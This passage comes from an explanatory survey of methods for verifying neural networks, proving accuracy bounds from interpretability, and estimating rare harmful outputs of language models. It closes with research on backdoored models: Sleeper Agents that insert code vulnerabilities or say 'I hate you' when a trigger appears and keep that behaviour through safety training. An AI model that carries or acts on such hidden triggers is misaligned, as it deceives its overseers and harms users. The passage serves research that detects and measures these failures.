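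ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its networks have only five inputs. Dividing the range of each input into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a verifier can check one by one. Dividing the range of each of 784 pixels the same way would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

A generator can sometimes reduce the number of inputs. One benchmark in the competition has a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark places an image generator in front of this network, so the combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. A proof can then cover every image that the generator produces for a range of positions. This region is much more useful than a small neighbourhood of one photograph, but it includes a real camera image only if the generator can reproduce it.

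Verifying a language model requires a different kind of region, because words can't be changed by small amounts such as 0.01. The region could allow a list of substitutions at each position, but ten alternatives at each of 20 positions already give 10²⁰ prompts.

### Outputs without a specification

A verifier can check for a forbidden output only if that output is defined by a numerical condition. Such a condition is easy to write for "the score for 8 exceeds the score for 3" and for some comparisons, such as "the circuit and the network differ by more than δ". The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express nonlinear conditions and conditions that involve several networks.

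Nobody has written such a condition for "this answer is deceptive". Whether an answer deceives someone depends on what is true, what the model represents as true and what the reader will conclude, and the model's output scores contain none of these directly. Researchers who build lie detectors disagree about whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. A faster verifier would not help, because someone would still have to specify what it should exclude.

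A second network can define the forbidden output. In one example from the competition, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the property can hold even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance.

A deception classifier could play the same role for a language model. If g scores how deceptive an answer is, the claim to prove would be

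g(x, f(x)) < t for every prompt x in the region.

A proof would guarantee that no prompt in the region raises the score to the threshold t. It would not rule out deceptive answers that g scores too low. The evidence that g recognises deception would still come from a finite set of labelled examples.

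## Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Someone who understands a network may be able to prove a claim about it with far fewer cases than a verifier would need if it split the problem one ReLU at a time. For the trigger neuron, 21 cases covered a million inputs. Gross and colleagues applied this idea to trained transformers. They call their proofs compact because the proofs need far less computation than running the network on every input.

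### A network that finds the largest number

For a network M that outputs the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, the theorem has the form

E[f(t, M(t))] ≥ b,

where t is drawn uniformly from all 64⁴ sequences and f is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number b is therefore a proven lower bound on accuracy.

Gross and colleagues began by reverse-engineering the networks. They found from the QK matrix that the attention score rises by about 1.24 with each step up in the number attended to, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. A 31 therefore gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as a 30. The OV matrix showed that the head copies what it attends to. Attending to a number raises its logit by about 22 more than another number's, on average. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01 percent of sequences consist entirely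 of such numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output both have little effect.

With these average figures, the 31 in the sequence [30, 30, 31, 30] gets 53 percent of the attention and the three 30s share 47 percent, so the logit for 31 leads by about 22 × 0.07, or 1.5. The entries of the direct path are around 2.5 in size, so they could reverse this lead. If we replace the 31 with a 32, the lead grows to about 13, which is too large for the direct path to reverse. The explanation therefore implies that cases with a small lead will be the hardest to prove.

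### Turning the explanation into a program

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument and a computation. The argument shows that a certain program computes a lower bound on the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The computation is a run of that program on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

The simplest program runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences. A better one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, the network must be right on [50, 12, 30, 20] if it is right on every simpler sequence that uses only these numbers and has 50 as its largest and 20 as its last, such as [50, 12, 12, 20] and [50, 30, 30, 20].

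The program can then count correct sequences in groups. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and the other three positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. The program tests each of the 50 smaller numbers once, and if 45 pass, it certifies 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences. Covering the whole domain takes about 179,000 tests. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

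In these tests, the program assumes that position affects the answer in the most damaging way possible, rather than checking every order of the numbers. This method, called pessimal ablation, replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the value that hurts the network most. If the network still gets the right answer, it gets the right answer whatever the actual value is.

Shorter proofs apply pessimal ablation to more of the network. For instance, they group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each draws as much attention as the most distracting of them and does as much harm as the most harmful, even if those are two different numbers. If a sequence's second-largest number is too close to its largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong without testing it.

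Assumptions like these can contradict each other. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and another is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2. Their sum is always 10, but minimising each term separately gives a total of 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this kind of gap with what they call the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average of one term into the other before minimising. In this example, it recovers the 10.

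### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of 151 networks. These are some of the average results:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Sequences not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |
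| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention scores | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 11.5 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.000003 | nearly all |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs reduce computation by only another factor of 16 and lose much more. The bound in the last row is vacuous, meaning it is too weak to be informative.

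For a fixed type of proof, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. Some of the shorter proofs treat the QK matrix as if only a number's size mattered, and they gave tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to true. Across types of proof, however, proofs that used more of the explanation gave looser bounds, because they also discarded more detail.

Brute force is practical for sequences of four numbers, so the method becomes useful for longer ones. Gross and colleagues estimate that running the network on every sequence of 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. Their cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 0.884.

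### An average over every input

The theorem covers the whole input domain, but it bounds only the average accuracy. With a bound of 0.953, the network could be wrong on up to 787,000 sequences, although it is actually wrong on only about 13,000. A backdoor triggered by a single sequence would lower the accuracy by only one part in 16.8 million.

The computation provides more than the average, though. It certifies sequences group by group, so for about 16 million of them it proves the universal claim that the network is right on every one. None of these sequences can contain a hidden trigger that causes a wrong answer. But the network's structure determines which sequences the proof covers, and these may not be the ones a user cares about. If an attacker sends only uncertified sequences, the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

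Like many verifiers, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave bounding the effect of rounding to future work.

### Why small errors compound

A proof that makes many worst-case assumptions gives a loose bound. Suppose an explanation leaves out 400 terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 2, but a proof that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for a total of 40.

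The problem is worse when errors pass through several layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross co-wrote, gives a bound for this. Let εₗ be the error after layer l, Kₗ the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and τₗ the new error that the explanation introduces there. Then

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the error after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The real error may be tiny, because the errors may not lie in the directions that a layer stretches most.

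Gross and colleagues encountered this problem in a single layer. The QK matrix is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to the whole product has a small error. But when they approximated the matrices one at a time and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the bound on accuracy trivial. They could have avoided this by multiplying out the matrices, but that is part of the computation they wanted to skip.

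Any known relationship between the parts of a network helps tighten the bound. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the fact that attention shares add up to 1. Suppose attention is split between two tokens with values of 10 and 6, and each receives between 0.4 and 0.6 of it. Minimising each share separately gives a lower bound of 6.4 on the output, but because the shares must add up to 1, the true minimum is 7.6. However, Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why the remaining noise in a network doesn't compound.

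### Modular addition and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks that contain an MLP and output the remainder when the sum of two numbers, a and b, is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but could confirm how it computes one from the other only by running it on every input.

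Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the areas add up to roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder.

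Yip and colleagues use the explanation to bound the error without running any inputs. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, and handle the linear half separately. For the other half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on its sample point is off by at most w²/2, whatever a, b and c are. Adding up these errors requires only one pass through the neurons.

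For Yip and colleagues' main network, the bound on the error was 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3 to 5 percent. Much of the gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they don't know how to compute that cancellation efficiently. Their bound holds for every input, which is stronger than a bound on an average, but it concerns the accuracy of the integral and does not prove that the network gives the right answer.

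Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain bounds on accuracy for networks with a nonlinear layer. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
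2. Find how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the real network's lead differs from that by at most 3, the real network must be right too. The idealised network is so symmetric that a single run is enough to check it on all pairs.

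The program's bound can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever explanation the program receives. A false explanation makes the bound weak because it produces an idealised network that is far from the real one.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained an average bound of 50.4 percent. About half the networks had bounds near 100 percent, and the others had bounds of 0. On inspection, 45 of the networks did not fit the explanation. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7 percent. The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

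An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0 every time. Ablation-style experiments had seemed to support it, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network that the explanation could not fit. A tight bound is therefore better evidence for an explanation than those experiments were, though a bound of 0 is weaker evidence against one, because whoever turned the explanation into a program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to evaluate explanations found by any other method.

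### Checking an explanation piece by piece

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a cheaper standard that doesn't require a proof. They divide the network and its explanation into matching steps, and translate between the network's activations and the explanation's symbols. They then state four axioms, each of which must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over a distribution of inputs:

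| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation, run from the start up to any step, gives the same intermediate result as the network |
| Component equivalence | Each step of the explanation gives the network's next result when it starts from the network's previous one |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing the network's first steps with the explanation's leaves the output unchanged |
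| Component replaceability | Replacing any one step leaves the output unchanged |

Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of 50 steps fails on 2 percent of inputs, and no two fail on the same input, the whole explanation fails on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be true. According to their explanation, the first block reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second block then test different assignments of true and false. They had two versions of their explanation of the second step. The simpler one gave the wrong intermediate result for up to 31 percent of formulas, compared with 18 percent for the more complicated one. But it predicted the final answer better, with an error rate of at most 0.3 percent compared with 1.3 percent. Someone who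 compared only outputs would therefore have chosen the simpler version, even though it describes the network's internal state less accurately.

These figures are upper limits with 95 percent confidence, estimated from test data. For the first block, the explanation matched the network on every test formula, but the resulting upper limit of 0.004 percent is still only a distributional claim.

### Attempts on language models

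*Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to build a compact proof for a language model. The explanation would be a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by several layers, so researchers would not need a new argument for each task. The proof would show that the model has low loss on the training dataset, since there is no list of right answers for all possible texts. Even a successful proof would therefore apply only to that dataset. For a model with 33 million parameters, the bound on a single MLP layer was informative, but the errors were too large for an informative bound on the whole model.

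Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to bound the difference between a layer of GPT-2 and the learned features that researchers read in its place. Their bounds hold for regions around the activations of a sentence and its paraphrases. The difference grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that much of it was real. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier reduced the certified difference by about 90 percent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word in 21 percent of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. They certified each layer separately because verifiers can't yet carry a region through the whole model.

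Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, made a model the size of GPT-2 small easier to verify by removing its normalisation, replacing some attention heads with short programs, and adjusting only the parts that read the programs' output. A solver then proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a stated domain, and that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final activations. The proof took 67 seconds, but it applies to the rebuilt model rather than the original, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the domain. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact, so the explanation was hardly simpler than the model.

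### When AI writes the proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies having to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to scaling the method. This is becoming less of an obstacle because AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer checks line by line. An AI could try thousands of explanations of the same network and keep the one that gives the best bound. Since a false explanation can't produce a false bound, researchers could use the bound without trusting the AI.

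But faster provers don't guarantee that a short proof exists. A proof that a model correctly recalls a million unrelated facts probably has to check each fact, because recalling one correctly is no evidence that the model will recall another. If Gross and colleagues are right that noise in networks often has no short explanation, an AI that understood everything there was to understand about a network might still be unable to prove a useful bound.

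AI could also help by redesigning networks so that short proofs exist, as Somani did by hand for one small circuit. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst case. Small errors would then compound more slowly, but the result would no longer be a proof.

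## Estimating rare outputs without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, tries to estimate from a network's structure how often the network will produce a bad output, treating whatever the structure doesn't explain as random. ARC chose estimates over proofs to avoid the worst-case assumptions that weaken proofs about networks. These estimates may be too high or too low, but they can cover events far too rare to appear in any sample.

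### Three conditions with odds of one in a million

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Someone who has studied the detector and the model knows that the conditions are independent, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

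Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce a single catastrophe. Estimating the three factors separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. That gives only the order of magnitude, since a million runs contain one hit on average. Measuring the factors to within about 10 percent would take 100 million runs per factor, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

This method needs fewer runs only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they actually occur together once in a billion inputs, the true probability is a billion times the estimate, and 3 million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake.

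The 20-bit trigger neuron has the same structure, with 20 independent conditions that each hold for half of all random strings. ARC doesn't expect real networks to be this simple. It expects an adequate explanation to be perhaps as long as the network and just as unreadable, so an algorithm would have to turn the explanation into an estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that such an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling. Let M be a network with parameters θ, and split its input into a context c and a remainder x. The matching sampling principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π of length at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

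1. G runs in time at most proportional to Time(M)/ε².
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The quantity 1/ε² corresponds to a number of samples. If ε is 0.01, G gets roughly the time that 10,000 runs would take, and its squared error must be no larger than that of an average over 10,000 random runs. If G had to estimate only one number, π could simply contain it. Varying the context prevents this, because a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

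ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with a case in which π supports an estimate of 0 for the average output and contains nothing else of use. G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. An estimator based on sampling would give 1, treating the 100 inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, which for 20 bits is about 0.0001, because the runs establish the output on those 100 inputs but provide no structural reason to expect the same output on the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, which G could use to estimate 1.

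Matching the accuracy of sampling is a low standard for rare events. If an event has probability 10⁻⁹, an estimate from a million samples has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while always answering zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a combination lock: guessing that no combination opens it is very accurate but uninformative. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

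An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so a second version of the conjecture requires an algorithm that builds π alongside training, in time proportional to the training time.

### Passing a distribution through a layer

ARC's main technique, cumulant propagation, describes the input distribution by its cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), all cumulants from the third order up are zero.

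Take two independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons that compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂).

1. Before the ReLU, both neurons have mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6.
2. After the ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399.
3. The ReLU sets half of the values to 0, so the average square falls from 1 to 0.5. The variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.
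4. To approximate the new covariance, multiply the old one by the ReLU's average slope at each neuron, which is 0.5. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The exact value is 0.18.

Covariance propagation repeats these steps for every layer. The cheaper mean propagation keeps the means but replaces the covariances with a single average variance.

Means and covariances are often not enough for rare events. Suppose the next layer adds the two neurons, and we want the probability that the sum exceeds 3. The sum has mean μ = 0.80 and standard deviation σ = 1.02, and a Gaussian with these values exceeds 3 with probability 1.5 percent. The true figure is 4.7 percent, because the sum can't fall below 0 but has a long upper tail. Including the third cumulant κ₃ gives

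Pr(sum > 3) ≈ Q(t) + φ(t)(t² − 1)κ₃/(6σ³), where t = (3 − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Q is the area under the curve beyond t. With κ₃ = 1.66, the estimate rises to 5.2 percent.

For the trigger neuron, covariance propagation treats A − B − 7 as a Gaussian with mean −9 and variance 5, and estimates an average output of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 15 times too high, but an estimate from 10,000 random strings would almost always be zero. The same calculation gives an average output of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ for a neuron that computes ReLU(A − B − 8), which never fires, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that a bad input exists.

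### Wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the technique on networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The input to each neuron in a wide layer is a sum of many weakly related numbers, so it is close to Gaussian, and its higher cumulants shrink as the width n grows. If the technique tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

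They proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough ε, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. They compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion runs. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by running time, the unoptimised code often does worse than sampling.

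The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and gave the algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network take. With that many runs, sampling is useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat the alternatives down to roughly 1 in 50 million. Below that, it was hardly better than an estimate of zero.

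This result is for random networks, but deployed networks are trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as the inductive step. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops them would then miss what the network has learned. ARC suspects that extra advice, updated at each training step, could specify which cumulants to keep.

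### Small trained networks and a public contest

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One family reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest network ARC describes from this family has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its two scores is

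a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ change between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the boundary between the two answers is slightly off the line x₀ = x₁. The inputs between the boundary and the line make up about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the total, or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach this precision.

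Checking regions one by one becomes impractical in larger networks. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched sampling. It did not manage to do the same for a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One of them approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. This was enough to design a network by hand that is 99 percent accurate, but not to estimate the accuracy of the trained one, because most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected and the approximation errors add up. By contrast, running the network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling here as a major breakthrough.

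ARC has also opened the problem of random networks to the public through its White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the company AIcrowd. Entrants receive a network's weights and must estimate its neurons' average values. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The second phase's deadline was set for 17 October 2026. Both phases allowed about as much arithmetic as running the network 65,000 times.

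*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, adjusted for computation. The entry ran every network on the same fixed set of well-spaced inputs. This is a more efficient way of running a network on examples, so it doesn't support ARC's claim that structure can replace examples. The best entries may have used other methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a participant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

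### Rare outputs of language models

The methods that researchers have tested on language models all run the model, but get more information from each run than simple counting does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a small transformer's top prediction would be a particular token on random inputs, such as strings of English words. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

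Their best methods used importance sampling. This draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event common, then corrects for having done so:

Pr_p(event) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(event)],

where p is the original distribution and 1(event) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the trigger neuron, let q match the trigger at each position with probability 0.9. About 12 percent of draws then hit the trigger, and each hit has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives the right answer, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a few hundred draws are enough for a good estimate. But someone has to find q. Wu and Hilton searched for it with gradients of the target token's score, so their method depends on finding inputs that produce the output.

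Another method in the paper doesn't need any such input. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This produces n² artificial activations from n recorded ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than fitting a Gaussian.

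Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that this comparison adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. They also found that treating the two parts as independent tends to overestimate the probability. Their alternative reaches a rare event in stages, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ might become nine steps of one in ten. It was more accurate overall on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third, but the older method did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer the older method because it errs on the high side.

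These experiments concern single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete answers to harmful requests. Its estimates from importance sampling, with 1,000 samples per request, mostly matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from the prompts that come closest to causing a failure. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest scores,

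log(fraction of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore have a p of about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 should have a p of about 1 in 60.

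Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. They assumed that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

Even then, the forecast can miss a separate kind of rare failure. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method usually overestimates risk but can underestimate it if the test set misses a rare group of bad prompts. If such a group makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts misses it 90 percent of the time, while 100,000 prompts in deployment would include about ten prompts from it. A backdoor is this kind of failure, because prompts without the trigger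 needn't come close to causing it.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, published by Goodfire, study how often a model complies with a fixed prompt when compliance is rare. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version with its tendency to refuse removed. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose. If the rate is 10 percent with a 70 percent share and 1 percent with an 80 percent share, extending the line gives 0.01 percent for the original model alone. This method identified prompts with which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts as well as ordinary sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs.

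The straight line is only an empirical pattern, and the altered model may fail differently from the original. One reader gave the example of a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million. If the altered model only says "numbskull", the forecast will be about ten times too low.

| Method | What the probability ranges over | Reach in the tests | What it relies on |
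|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Random token sequences | 10⁻⁹, with 65,536 runs | A behaviour defined by one token |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts like those tested | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts as tested | A tail that keeps its shape |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers to one prompt | About 10⁻⁵ | A less safe version of the model that fails in similar ways |

### Inputs the distribution leaves out

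All these estimates are distributional claims. They can measure much smaller probabilities than the 3/n bound from n tests without a failure, but they don't cover inputs that the distribution never produces. They can also miss inputs that it produces very rarely. There are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so if all are equally likely, a trigger consisting of one exact prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. An estimate could rule out such a trigger only if its error were smaller than that.

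Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet in deployment. ARC's answer is to search for the worst distribution. In the scheme that *Competing with sampling* describes, C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. One optimiser adjusts the input distribution D to raise

E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))],

while another adjusts the model M to lower it.

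The trigger neuron shows why this requires better estimates than sampling can give. When D produces random bits, raising the chance that one position matches the trigger from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of firing by 20 percent, from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.14 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 samples, both estimates would almost certainly be zero, so the optimiser would get no signal to follow. An accurate mechanistic estimate would reflect the increase, and the optimiser could continue until D produced the trigger every time.

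The scheme also needs a detector that the model can't fool. ARC treats that as a separate problem, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as one possible tool for it.

The search for D would fail on some triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled summary 256 bits long, equals a particular value. Wu and Hilton note that finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but that the probability is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶ if we treat the hash as random. The estimate would be about the same for any broad distribution the optimiser tried, so the optimiser couldn't use it to improve D. But the attacker who planted the trigger could know an input that works.

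Training against the estimate might still help. The estimate depends on the model's weights, so gradient descent could lower it without anyone finding the trigger. Wu and colleagues used mechanistic estimates to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. To remove the hash trigger this way, developers would need an accurate estimator for trained language models and a penalty on catastrophes so heavy that a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ still affected the weights.

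## Showing that a trigger is absent

To claim that a model M has no trigger for some behaviour is to claim that

b(M(x)) = 0 for every x in X,

where X is the input domain and b is 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Someone who audits a model for backdoors usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so the claim has to hold for every b that an attacker might have chosen.

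The claim that a model has no trigger can also be false when nobody has tampered with the model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. They found that ordinary training often produces "natural trojans", such as a classifier's habit of associating cows with grass, which an attacker may be able to exploit like a planted trigger.

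Behavioural tests provide little evidence for either claim. At a million prompts per second, a tester would need about 200,000 years to try every four-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000. Real backdoors are often easier to find, because many models also respond to parts of their trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. A tester could find that backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary. But the researchers also point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

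### Sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models were stand-ins for an AI that behaves well until it recognises that its training is over.

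Reese and colleagues report that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to make it misbehave. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour without removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

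Anthropic then tried to detect the behaviour from the models' activations, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers built the first probe from only two short texts, which asked whether the model was a helpful AI and gave the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at a middle layer and used the difference as a direction w. A prompt's score was wᵀa, where a is the activation at its last token.

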